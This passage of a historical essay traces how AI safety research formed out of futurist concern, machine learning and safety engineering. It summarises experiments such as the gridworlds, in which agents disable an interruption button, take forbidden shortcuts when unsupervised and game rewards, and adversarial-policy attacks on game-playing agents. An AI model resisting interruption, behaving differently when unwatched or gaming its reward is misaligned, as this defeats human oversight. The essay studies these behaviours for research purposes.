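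Stuart Russell fits that description much better. He had worked on AI since the 1980s, and in 1998, before Yudkowsky's institute existed, he proposed inverse reinforcement learning as a way to model how people and animals behave. The method later became central to his work on safety. His textbook with Peter Norvig includes the question "What if we succeed?", and its 2010 edition covers Yudkowsky's proposals for friendly AI, so Russell knew the futurists' arguments years before he campaigned on the subject.

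In 2014 Russell named two dangers, which Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues quote as their starting point in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A system's objective may not match human values, and a capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources whatever its objective, much as Omohundro had argued. In August 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) described Russell as an increasingly strong advocate of safety research. His new centre at Berkeley was to study how machines can learn what people really want. Russell thus applied an older technical method to a concern that the futurists had already stated, but the method came from research on learning and behaviour and had little to do with reliability.

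### From theory to neural networks

Paul Christiano moved in the opposite direction, from concern about advanced AI to work on training neural networks. At the 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser reported that "Paul", evidently Christiano, was developing "probabilistic metamathematics", which used probabilities to try to get around the limits on how far a logical system can describe its own truths. This work had come out of a MIRI workshop in November 2012. In May 2015, when he was a doctoral student in the theory of computing at Berkeley, Christiano advised a funder on the risks of AI. In Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), he argues that a safety-minded funder would probably reduce those risks by entering the field, even if some of its grants sped up AI. By July 2017 he and Amodei were the only members of OpenAI's safety team, with a third about to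 join.

Jan Leike wrote his doctoral thesis under Marcus Hutter, the theorist of idealised general intelligence, and in 2016 published a paper with two MIRI researchers on agents that reason about one another. He then joined the AI company DeepMind and turned to experiments. Viktoriya (Victoria) Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 while doing a doctorate in statistics at Harvard. Her thesis was on interpretable models, so she was working in mainstream machine learning and in a futurist organisation at the same time. She joined DeepMind in 2016.

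### Robustness researchers

Dan Hendrycks and Adam Gleave belonged to a slightly younger group. In 2016 Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed that a network's own confidence is a simple baseline for detecting mistakes and unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks has since credited 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation from the effective altruism movement, with his focus on AI safety, though he denies being an advocate of the movement. It is uncertain whether that advice came before his first work on robustness. The order is clearer for Gleave, who began his doctorate with Russell in 2017. He was already working at a centre founded to align advanced AI with human wishes when he published his best-known attack on game-playing agents in 2019.

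Ian Goodfellow's career is better evidence for a separate origin, because he studied adversarial examples before he and his colleagues called them a safety problem. His 2014 paper on the subject did not cite the futurists. In 2016 he worked at OpenAI alongside Amodei and Christiano. In February 2017 he and several colleagues published a post there that presented adversarial examples as a concrete problem in AI safety that researchers could work on in the short term.

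Thomas Dietterich had also worked on machine learning for decades before he discussed superintelligence on the AAAI panel. He remained doubtful about an intelligence explosion but still took part in the new field. He accepted a grant from the Future of Life Institute to study anomaly detection, and devoted his AAAI presidential address to making AI robust. He also talked to researchers at MIRI. Taylor and colleagues there tell the story, perhaps a legend, of an American army network that learned to distinguish Soviet from American tanks by the weather in the photographs. Dietterich told them about a similar failure in his own laboratory, where a classifier identified insects on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy by relying on the size of bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day each slide was made.

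### Workshops and MIRI's second agenda

Dietterich and Steinhardt helped organise the workshop "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at a leading machine-learning conference in New York in June 2016. The other organisers included Percy Liang, the Stanford researcher who had commented on Steinhardt's essay, and Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch of MIRI. Researchers could attend to learn about distribution shift without having a view on superintelligence. Workshops with the same name followed in December 2016 and August 2017.

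Five days after the New York workshop, the White House and Carnegie Mellon University held a workshop on safety and control in Pittsburgh. It was one of four public AI events that the White House co-hosted that summer. Conn (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, recalls that speakers at these events often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. But when they described their research, they raised control and transparency, which she thought mattered for advanced AI too. The short-term and long-term problems were similar, but the speakers' refusal to discuss the long term suggests that many of them had not taken up their problems with it in mind.

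Taylor, Yudkowsky and two other MIRI researchers published their agenda for machine-learning systems shortly after "Concrete Problems". They spent less time than Amodei and colleagues on existing research programmes and more on new directions. The table pairs each of their eight research areas with the closest problem in "Concrete Problems".

| MIRI's research area | Aim | Closest problem in "Concrete Problems" |
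|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Notice when the training data leave a new case open, and ask a person | Distribution shift |
| Robust human imitation | Imitate people who are doing complicated tasks | None |
| Informed oversight | Help an overseer to judge what the system has done | Scalable oversight |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Pursue goals about the world, not about sensor readings | Reward hacking |
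| Conservative concepts | Learn concepts that leave out very unusual cases | None |
| Impact measures | Reach a goal with few side effects | Negative side effects |
| Mild optimization | Stop once the goal is well enough achieved | None |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Remove default reasons to deceive people or compete for resources | None |

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that conversations with Christiano inspired some of these topics, which explains part of the overlap. They also use the robustness literature in detail, citing Goodfellow's 2014 paper on overconfident networks and comparing disguised tanks with spammers who change their messages to get past a filter.

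Taylor and colleagues wanted stricter guarantees than these methods usually give. Conformal prediction, for example, gives a set of possible labels that, under certain assumptions, contains the right one about 95% of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, that allows about 50 misses, and a single miss could be too many for the systems MIRI had in mind. They wanted a guarantee that a system would make no significant mistakes at all after some period of learning, and they observed that safety-critical systems need guarantees of this kind. But safe exploration, the problem with the closest ties to control engineering, is missing from their list.

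The organisers of the 2019 safety workshops also had mixed backgrounds. Those who organised the January workshop at the AAAI conference included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and specialists in the assurance of industrial systems. In May, Krakovna helped organise a workshop on specification, robustness and assurance at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

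### Open Philanthropy's advisers and grants

Karnofsky once took the lack of expert support for MIRI as a sign that experts had strong arguments against it. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he attributes his change of mind to conversations with machine-learning researchers, Russell's agreement with parts of *Superintelligence* and reports from Puerto Rico. He concluded that no mainstream field had the relevant expertise, because the risks did not correspond to any recognisable near-term problem. This conclusion did not account for safety engineers, whose work MIRI had cited and whom Muehlhauser had interviewed.

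Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, published its case for funding the subject in May 2016, a month before "Concrete Problems". The problems it lists include systems that seize control of their own rewards, actions with unreasonably far-reaching effects, and large changes in a system's inputs, which correspond to three of the paper's five. It also uses Yudkowsky's phrase "context changes". Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were advising Karnofsky at the time, so the two lists probably came out of the same discussions, and we can't treat them as independent evidence that these problems mattered. Karnofsky worried about an "echo chamber". His staff asked 35 researchers outside their circle for their views, with an emphasis on sceptics, and spoke to 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, though a few well-known researchers they suspected were sceptical declined to talk.

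The grants soon became large. In August 2016 the organisation recommended $5,555,550 over five years for Russell's centre. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016), one aim was to help establish AI safety as a research field. MIRI received $500,000 the same year. In 2017 Liang's group at Stanford, where Steinhardt was working on robustness, received about $1.3 million. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) records another $200,000 for students and postdoctoral researchers at Russell's centre. Russell and Liang had both published on related subjects before any of these grants, so the money did not start their work.

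The largest grant, $30 million over three years from March 2017, went to OpenAI. That was about nine times as much per year as Russell's centre got. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety work. It also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who were both OpenAI researchers and advisers to Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. With so few people involved, ideas could pass between the two groups through friendships or shared housing without appearing in citations.

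As of late 2026, Amodei leads Anthropic. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) describes it as an AI safety company that he and Daniela founded in 2021 with five others, including Olah. Karnofsky has since joined the company, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

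## What joint experiments found, 2017 to 2019

In June 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind reported that they had taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without writing a definition of a backflip. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the robot and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. After 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could backflip repeatedly and land upright each time. Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues described the work in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017).

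The method trains two neural networks side by side. One is a reward model, which estimates the reward at each moment of a clip. If the estimates for two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the reward model gives two clips total rewards of 2 and 1, it predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first. Chess ratings turn a difference in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the second network, the robot's policy, to maximise predicted reward. The robot's new behaviour provides new clips for people to compare.

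On eight standard tasks for simulated robots, training on 700 comparisons gave results nearly as good as training on the true reward. On Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. In the racing game Enduro, training on people's judgements worked better than training on the score with a similar algorithm, because people favoured any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. Each result with real human feedback comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

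One variation tested a remedy from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a reward function that is trained in advance and then frozen. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, some agents learned to avoid losing points in the table-tennis game Pong but not to win any, and played endless rallies. These agents had reached situations that were not in the reward function's training data. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented this.

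Christiano and colleagues cite Bostrom and Russell for the concern behind the work, a mismatch between people's values and a machine's objective. They cite machine-learning papers from 2012 and 2014 for the method, and say that they follow the same basic approach on much harder tasks. The experiment therefore has a futurist motive, but its method comes from research on learning preferences and draws little on reliability engineering. It also influenced later work more than the other experiments described here. DeepMind researchers built a research programme on it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, and *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites it alongside later work that used human feedback to train language models to summarise text and follow instructions.

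### Small worlds with a hidden score

Later in 2017, a DeepMind team that included Leike, Krakovna and Orseau turned eight safety problems into games on grids of at most ten squares by ten (*AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic et al. 2017). Each game has a reward, which the agent sees and learns from, and a performance score, which the agent never sees and which measures what the designers want. The team calls a problem one of specification if the two scores differ, and one of robustness if they are the same and something else makes the task hard.

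They trained two reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each game.

| Problem | Type | What could go wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | Specification | The agent presses a button that stops people from halting it | A2C pressed it, Rainbow did not |
| Side effects | Specification | It pushes a box into a corner for good | Both did |
| Absent supervisor | Specification | It takes a forbidden short cut when nobody is watching | Both did |
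| Reward gaming | Specification | It puts a bucket on its head so that all the tomatoes look watered | Both did |
| Self-modification | Robustness | It drinks whisky, which makes its later moves mostly random | Rainbow did, a variant of it did not |
| Distribution shift | Robustness | Lava lies one square away from where it was in training | Both did badly |
| Adversaries | Robustness | A foe guesses its choice and hides the reward elsewhere | A2C coped, Rainbow did not |
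| Safe exploration | Robustness | It falls into water while learning | Both fell in more than 100 times |

The four failures of specification are unsurprising, since neither algorithm had any way to learn about the hidden score. Leike and colleagues admit this and defend the games as illustrations of how a faulty reward affects behavior. The lava result is more informative because the reward favored success. The agents earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost one per step, yet they averaged below −70 on the shifted map, where some ran straight into the lava.

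Both sides of the field contributed. Toby Ord suggested the tomato game, and Max Harms and others at MIRI helped develop the absent supervisor game. Leike and colleagues compare the absent supervisor game to Bostrom's "treacherous turn" and to diesel cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests. They recommend methods from robust control for the lava game and follow the literature on safe exploration, including García and Fernández, for the water game.

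"AI Safety Gridworlds" argued that specification deserved higher priority than robustness. An agent that becomes more robust usually earns more reward, so it has an incentive to fix its weaknesses, but a faulty reward gives it no incentive to correct the fault. The paper's lava game counts against this argument, because the incentive works only on failures that the agent meets while it is still learning, and these agents first met the shifted lava in the test.

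### Specification, robustness and assurance

Leike and colleagues left out interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network) and formal verification because neither suited a grid environment. They added that tests can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none. To include such work, DeepMind's safety researchers added a third category, assurance, to specification and robustness in 2018. Specification means that a system's behaviour matches its designer's intentions, robustness means that it stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings, and assurance means that its human operators can easily analyse and understand it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later used the same three categories to introduce the subject.

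The scheme sorts problems by what goes wrong, regardless of who first raised them. Specification covers both the futurists' wireheading machines and the flawed requirements behind most of the accidents Leveson had studied. Robustness covers the statisticians' shifted data, the security researchers' adversarial examples and the control engineers' disturbances. The Mars lander belongs under all three headings because its requirements omitted the false signal, its software received an input the programmers had not allowed for, and nobody on Earth could notice and correct the mistake in time.

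A researcher who studied noisy speech and one who feared superintelligence could thus find their work in the same diagram without agreeing about the future. This made the scheme useful for holding a field together, but it is poor evidence of where the work came from, since it groups any two problems of the same kind. Its vocabulary can also mislead. For Rushby in the 1980s, "assurance" meant evidence, gathered largely before use, that a program was fit for its purpose, whereas in the new scheme it mostly meant understanding a system that nobody could verify in that way. CSET notes that control theory helps engineers guarantee that an aircraft has a very low chance of failure, and that machine learning has nothing comparable.

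### Looking for failures on purpose

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) studied the old problem of testing for rare disasters. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who picked starting positions at random would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, so testing would take longer than training.

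The team's solution was to use falls by earlier versions of the same agent, which had fallen much more often, to train a network that predicts which starting positions are dangerous. The tester draws many positions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats. In the typical case, this found a fall in 33 episodes, about 3,100 times faster than random testing. For a simulated racing car, the method was 198 times faster than random testing.

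A tester who deliberately chooses hard cases sees failures more often than they normally occur. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance weights, which statisticians use for shifted data. Suppose that one starting position in 1,000 is risky, and that the agent falls from 1% of the risky positions and never from the others. Its true failure rate is one in 100,000. A tester who picks risky positions half the time sees a fall once in 200 trials, a rate of 0.005. Giving each fall a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 changes the estimate to 0.005 × 0.002, which is again one in 100,000. In the humanoid experiment, 15,000 weighted trials gave an estimate as reliable as one from 510,000 random trials.

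Butler and Finelli had shown in 1993 why nobody could extrapolate a program's reliability from its earlier, buggier versions. Uesato and colleagues use earlier versions only to decide where to look for failures, so a poor prediction makes their estimate less precise without biasing it on average. But if the network fails to predict one kind of failure, a short test will usually miss it too and underestimate the risk. The approach also assumes that a good agent fails in ways related to those of its predecessors. Uesato and colleagues cite work on adversarial examples and the statistics of rare events, but not Butler and Finelli or Littlewood and Strigini, so they seem to have come across the reliability engineers' problem independently. Researchers later applied a similar idea on a larger scale, using language models to search for failures in other language models.

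In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis, Russell and three others at Berkeley searched for failures by changing the opponent rather than the starting position. They used a simulated game in which one humanoid runs for a finish line and another tries to block it. The runner had learned by playing against a blocker that was also learning, which should have made it hard to beat. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games against it. The team then trained a new blocker against this one runner, for less than 3% as long as the runner had trained. The new blocker won 86% of games. It never stood up but crumpled to the ground in odd positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

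To find out why, they hid the blocker's movements by always showing the runner a blocker in a typical starting position. The runner then beat the new blocker in 99% of games, but did worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78%. So the new blocker had been winning by influencing what the runner saw. Blockers that lay still or moved at random won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone was not enough.

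Retraining the runner against the blocker cut the blocker's wins from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runner and found a new blocker that won at least as often as the first, this time by lying down and tripping the runner. The new attack, unlike the first, was physical, which they took as a sign that more rounds of retraining might help.

The paper draws on research into adversarial examples and robust decision-making. It justifies attacking a fixed runner on the grounds that people who build safety-critical systems validate a model and then freeze it. NASA had done this with its F-15 network in 1999. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) continued this line of work.

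### Limits taken from safety engineering

Achiam, who had introduced constrained policy optimisation (CPO) in 2017, later built a common test for safe exploration with Amodei and Alex Ray at OpenAI. According to the announcement, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the aim was algorithms that are safe even while they learn. The suite has three simulated robots, which must reach a place, press a button or push a box while avoiding fragile vases, moving objects and other dangers. The three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty combine to make 18 environments, and the layout changes in every episode so that a robot can't memorise a safe path. Each unsafe contact adds to a penalty that is kept separate from the reward.

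*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, compared five algorithms. PPO and TRPO ignore the cost. Two others add a penalty that rises while the robot is over its cost limit, and the fifth is CPO. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, on a scale where PPO scores 1.

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate during training |
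|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with adjusting penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with adjusting penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The adjusting penalties kept the robots close to the limit, but the robots lost two thirds or more of their reward. CPO went far over the limit. In 2017 Achiam and colleagues had ranked CPO above the adjusting penalties. The new result is credible partly because Achiam was reporting that his own algorithm did worse.

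Ray and colleagues justify limits by arguing that making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards, and they cite a risk assessment textbook and NASA's safety practice. These citations finally show a traceable influence from safety engineers, but they support a formalism that operations researchers had already supplied.

Ray and colleagues also answer an objection from alignment researchers, that somebody has to write the cost function and may write it wrongly, so a limit seems only to move the specification problem elsewhere. They reply that people could teach a machine its costs by example, just as they teach it rewards, and that prohibitions should transfer between tasks better than rewards do. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for another, but "do not strike a person" applies to both. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the costs in Safety Gym are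 all handwritten. Gu and colleagues list both Safety Gym and the gridworlds among the popular benchmarks of 2022, and *GUARD* (2023) builds on Safety Gym.

### Do tiny changes to an image matter?

By 2018 researchers had written many papers on fooling machine learning systems with image changes too small for people to notice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked who would attack a system that way. They argued that anyone who studies an attack for security reasons should describe at least one realistic situation in which an attacker would face the same restrictions. Real attackers can usually make a new image from scratch, or try pictures until the system gets one wrong. Biggio and Roli had similarly criticized measuring the smallest change that fools a system.

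Ian Goodfellow, who had helped start this research, was among Gilmer's co-authors. Two months later he helped propose a contest without the small-change rule. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) asked defenders to build a program that tells birds from bicycles. The program could decline to answer, but it had to classify at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly. Attackers got its complete code and could submit any picture, provided that several human judges agreed unanimously on what it showed. One confident mistake would break a defence. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money.

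The organisers, from Google Brain and OpenAI, planned to begin the contest once defenders had beaten three fixed attacks in a warm-up. Their paper proposes the contest and reports no results from it. Attacks with no limit on how much the input can be changed later became the normal kind against language models.

Brown and colleagues wanted systems that never make confident mistakes, because such a guarantee would prevent accidents as well as attacks. This is a reason to study the worst case even where no attacker exists, and it gets stronger as systems are trusted with more. Uesato and colleagues imagined a car maker for whom one crash outweighs 100 million miles of good driving, so that good average performance hardly matters. A learning agent can also act as the attacker, as Amodei and colleagues had warned in 2016. The endless rallies in Pong were a mild example.

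However, the worst case may be the wrong measure for ordinary accidents. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), Hendrycks and Dietterich followed the example of speech researchers, who had long tested their systems on street noise and background chatter. With a grant from the Future of Life Institute, they applied 15 kinds of damage, such as fog, blur and pixelation, to a standard set of photographs, each at five levels of severity. For each kind, they added up a classifier's error rates over the five levels and divided the total by the same sum for AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. They then averaged the results over the 15 kinds.

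On this scale AlexNet scores 100 and a newer network, ResNet-50, scores 76.7, which means ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes on damaged pictures. But its error rate on clean pictures is also lower, 23.9% against 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the errors that the damage added, ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. Accuracy had improved for years, but robustness itself had barely improved. Some larger networks did better, with scores as low as 80.

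The benchmark drew a complaint much like Gilmer's. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes critics who say the benchmark understates robustness in many uses because it treats all image damage as unexpected, even when a system encounters the same damage repeatedly.

Protection against tiny changes helps with some other disturbances but not all. Brown and colleagues note that a defence against small changes to pixels doesn't protect against small rotations. But Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a defence that attackers had already broken, and found that it made a network change its answer 41% less often under slight, ordinary disturbances. Gilmer and colleagues were right that the small-change rule rarely describes a real attacker. The rule can still be a convenient exercise, but researchers who use it have to show separately that their defences help against other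 changes too.

### Would the results carry over?

For people who fear superintelligence, experiments with grids and simulated robots matter only if the lessons still hold for much more capable systems. In 2018 one critic compared safety researchers to city planners of the 1890s. New York then had more than 100,000 working horses, and their manure threatened public health. A sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove it. But cars replaced the horses and created a new problem, exhaust fumes, which manure experts had not studied. Future AI might likewise have no separate training phase, no reward and no fixed tasks, in which case methods for specifying rewards would be of little use.

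Christiano had already given one answer in 2016: AI that matches people might come from existing methods, without any new idea about how intelligence works, and research on those methods would then apply directly to it. Leike and colleagues defended their grids more modestly, arguing that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such a simple world is unlikely to be safe in the real one. The grids are therefore useful for rejecting algorithms, but an algorithm that passes may still be dangerous.

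Findings from these experiments have so far had a mixed record of carrying over to new settings. Learning from preferences carried over from simulated robots to language models, but the ranking of CPO against methods that adjust penalties did not hold even on a different set of simulated robots.

Neither case shows what happens when people can no longer judge a machine's work. Anyone can see which of two clips looks more like a backflip. Christiano and colleagues suspected that their method failed on Qbert because short clips of that game are confusing. They found that longer clips of Atari games were often easier to compare, but a longer clip may not help someone judge a plan they don't understand.

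## Safety engineers who remained a separate field, 2016 to 2026

While OpenAI and DeepMind were training simulated robots, other researchers were asking what evidence would satisfy a certifier that a neural network could be used in a car or an aircraft. Most of their work remained outside the field that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had helped to create.

### What an average error leaves out

Five months before that paper appeared, Varshney (2016), a researcher at IBM, asked in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* whether the usual way of training models is good enough when lives depend on them. Varshney used a definition from the engineering literature, in which safety means reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of outcomes bad enough to count as harm. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the probabilities.

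Training minimises an average loss, so at best it reduces risk. It does not help when nobody knows how far the data the model meets in use have shifted from its training data. If some kinds of case are missing from the training data, the model's answers in those cases depend entirely on assumptions built into it. An average is also of little use to someone who will use the model only a few times. Suppose a diagnostic program is wrong about 1% of patients. A hospital that uses it on 20 patients has an 18% chance of at least one mistake, which would make the hospital's own error rate at least 5%.

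Varshney divided applications into two types. Safety matters in the first, which includes medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing. It does not in the second, which includes choosing news stories for a website and transcribing speech, because mistakes do little harm and data are plentiful. Amodei later said that failing speech recognisers had made him think about safety, but by Varshney's definition they were hardly a safety problem. The two men wrote about the same weakness in the same year for different reasons, so one need not have influenced the other.

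Varshney then looked for machine-learning versions of four standard engineering strategies. The first is to design the hazard out, as when an airship's builders do without hydrogen. For a model, this could mean using only inputs that cause the outcome, in a form that people can read. Another is to leave a reserve, as when a bridge can carry more than its expected load. Let θ stand for the unknown conditions of use, R(h, θ) for the risk of model h under them, and R*(θ) for the lowest risk that anyone could achieve by knowing θ. The designer then picks the model that minimises

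max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ)

Suppose the lowest possible error rate is 2% for young patients and 6% for old ones. A model with error rates of 2% and 12% has twice the lowest possible rate for old patients. A model with rates of 3% and 6.6% has at most 1.5 times the lowest possible rate for either group, so it is better by this measure, even though the first model has the lower average error rate if 90% of patients are young.

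A system can also be designed to fail safely, as an electrical fuse is. A model can do this by declining to answer and referring the case to a person. A model's confidence often depends on how far a case lies from the boundary between two answers, but that distance means little where there were no training data, so Varshney would send every rare case to a person. The last strategy is to add safeguards around the system, such as audits and warnings. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) extended the same definition to machines that act on the physical world.

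### Proofs about small networks

Formal verification made unexpected progress on aircraft. ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system, advises turning left or right. Its table of advice took up more than two gigabytes, which worried engineers because certified aircraft computers have little memory. They trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. But a network also gives advice for situations between the table's entries, and even 1.5 million simulated encounters could not show that all of this advice was sound.

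*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to prove properties of these networks. Each of a network's 300 inner nodes adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If we knew which nodes were passing on zero, the network would reduce to linear equations, and standard methods could determine whether any input breaks a requirement. However, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations to check, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

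Reluplex starts by letting a node's output be inconsistent with its input. It solves the linear equations, then repairs the inconsistent nodes one at a time. If it has repaired the same node five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one where the node outputs zero and one where it doesn't. Often only about a tenth of the nodes needed splits. General-purpose solvers answered at most three of eight simple questions about the networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

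The team then checked ten harder requirements, each by searching for an input that would violate it. The table gives some of the results.

| Requirement | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Never "clear of conflict" in certain cases with the other aircraft directly ahead | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
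| "Strong right" if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | Out of time | – |
| After "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" if the vertical separation is large | 1 | Violation found | 11 hours |

The violation confirmed a disagreement with the original table that engineers had also seen in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network. Another requirement failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which the requirement had not allowed for. A proof tool can therefore expose a flawed requirement as well as a flawed network, but a person has to decide which is wrong.

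Reluplex can also prove that no small change to a given input alters the advice, whereas Mądry and colleagues could only search for such changes. Katz and colleagues cite Goodfellow's work on adversarial examples and treat robustness to them as a safety matter, a clear case of contact between two engineering streams. The proofs are not completely certain, because the program rounds its numbers. The requirements also describe only what the networks advise, and proving that aircraft which follow the advice will not collide would additionally take something like the method of Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues.

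*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. The approach still needs a written requirement to check. Engineers can write one for ACAS Xu's five inputs, such as distance and speed, but not for pedestrians in a camera image.

### From a braking rule to a safety argument

Researchers at the University of York developed a method for building safety cases for learned components that relies mainly on test evidence. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build the safety case alongside the component in six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The method applies to models that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before anyone uses them, which excludes machines that learn by trial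 and error in service.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues tried the method on an emergency brake that exists only in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if the network finds one.

The chain begins with one requirement for the whole system, that it brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. If the system misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, but if it brakes hard for a traffic cone, the driver can do almost nothing, and the result may also be fatal. The network therefore has to recognise pedestrians and reject objects unlike those it was trained to recognise. Borg and colleagues set numerical limits for this. For example, the network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and may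 produce false detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres.

These limits apply only within an operational design domain, the conditions engineers design a system for. Here the domain is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 kilometres per hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

The images must therefore show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, from every angle, and at every pace up to a run. The team generated 4,928 scenes with eight simulated people and 100 with simple shapes such as cones. They trained the network on three of the people and tested it on two others during development. They kept the last three, including the only child, for final verification, so that the network could not pass by memorising particular people.

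In development tests on more than 105,000 images, the network missed 173 pedestrians within 80 metres, well inside the limit, but made 444 false detections (0.42%), four times as many as allowed. The team then added a second network that rejects unfamiliar images. False detections fell to 13 and missed pedestrians rose to 193, both acceptable. Because a mistake on one image does not necessarily make the car brake wrongly, the team also specified 38 complete driving scenarios, 25 with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape.

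The safety case runs the chain in reverse. The tests support the numerical limits, the limits support the two requirements on the network, and those support the braking rule. A reviewer can challenge each step separately. The required accuracy of 93% deserves a challenge because Borg and colleagues took it from an example in York's guidance and then checked it in simulation, but nobody derived it from how many deaths the public would accept. The method is also laborious, requiring 34 documents and other pieces of evidence for one pedestrian on an empty, sunny road. Borg and colleagues warn against ever using the system in a real vehicle.

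### Standards in 2026

Four documents matter most for neural networks in road vehicles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026) still treats the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 as the baseline.

| Document | What it covers | An example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Hazards from faults in electronics and software | The camera's processor crashes |
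| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards from a system that has no fault but isn't good enough | Low sun hides a pedestrian |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Hazards from AI components | The training images include no children |
| UL 4600 | The evidence behind claims that an automated vehicle is safe | The test roads differ from the real ones |

Engineers use the ISO documents together. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), for instance, applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a program that estimates a battery's charge. It leaves out ISO 21448 because the program needs no complex sensors.

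According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), neither of the two older ISO standards explicitly mentions deep neural networks, and even the newer documents don't fully cover their weaknesses. ISO/PAS 8800, a document for car makers, also has a few short sections on value alignment, a term from research on advanced AI. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), an assessment of language models in vehicles, describes the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 as incomplete for such models.

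Aviation has moved more cautiously. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency as the agency's first usable guidance on machine learning. The guidance covered only the lowest level of automation, in which the system assists a person.

### Ward's two communities

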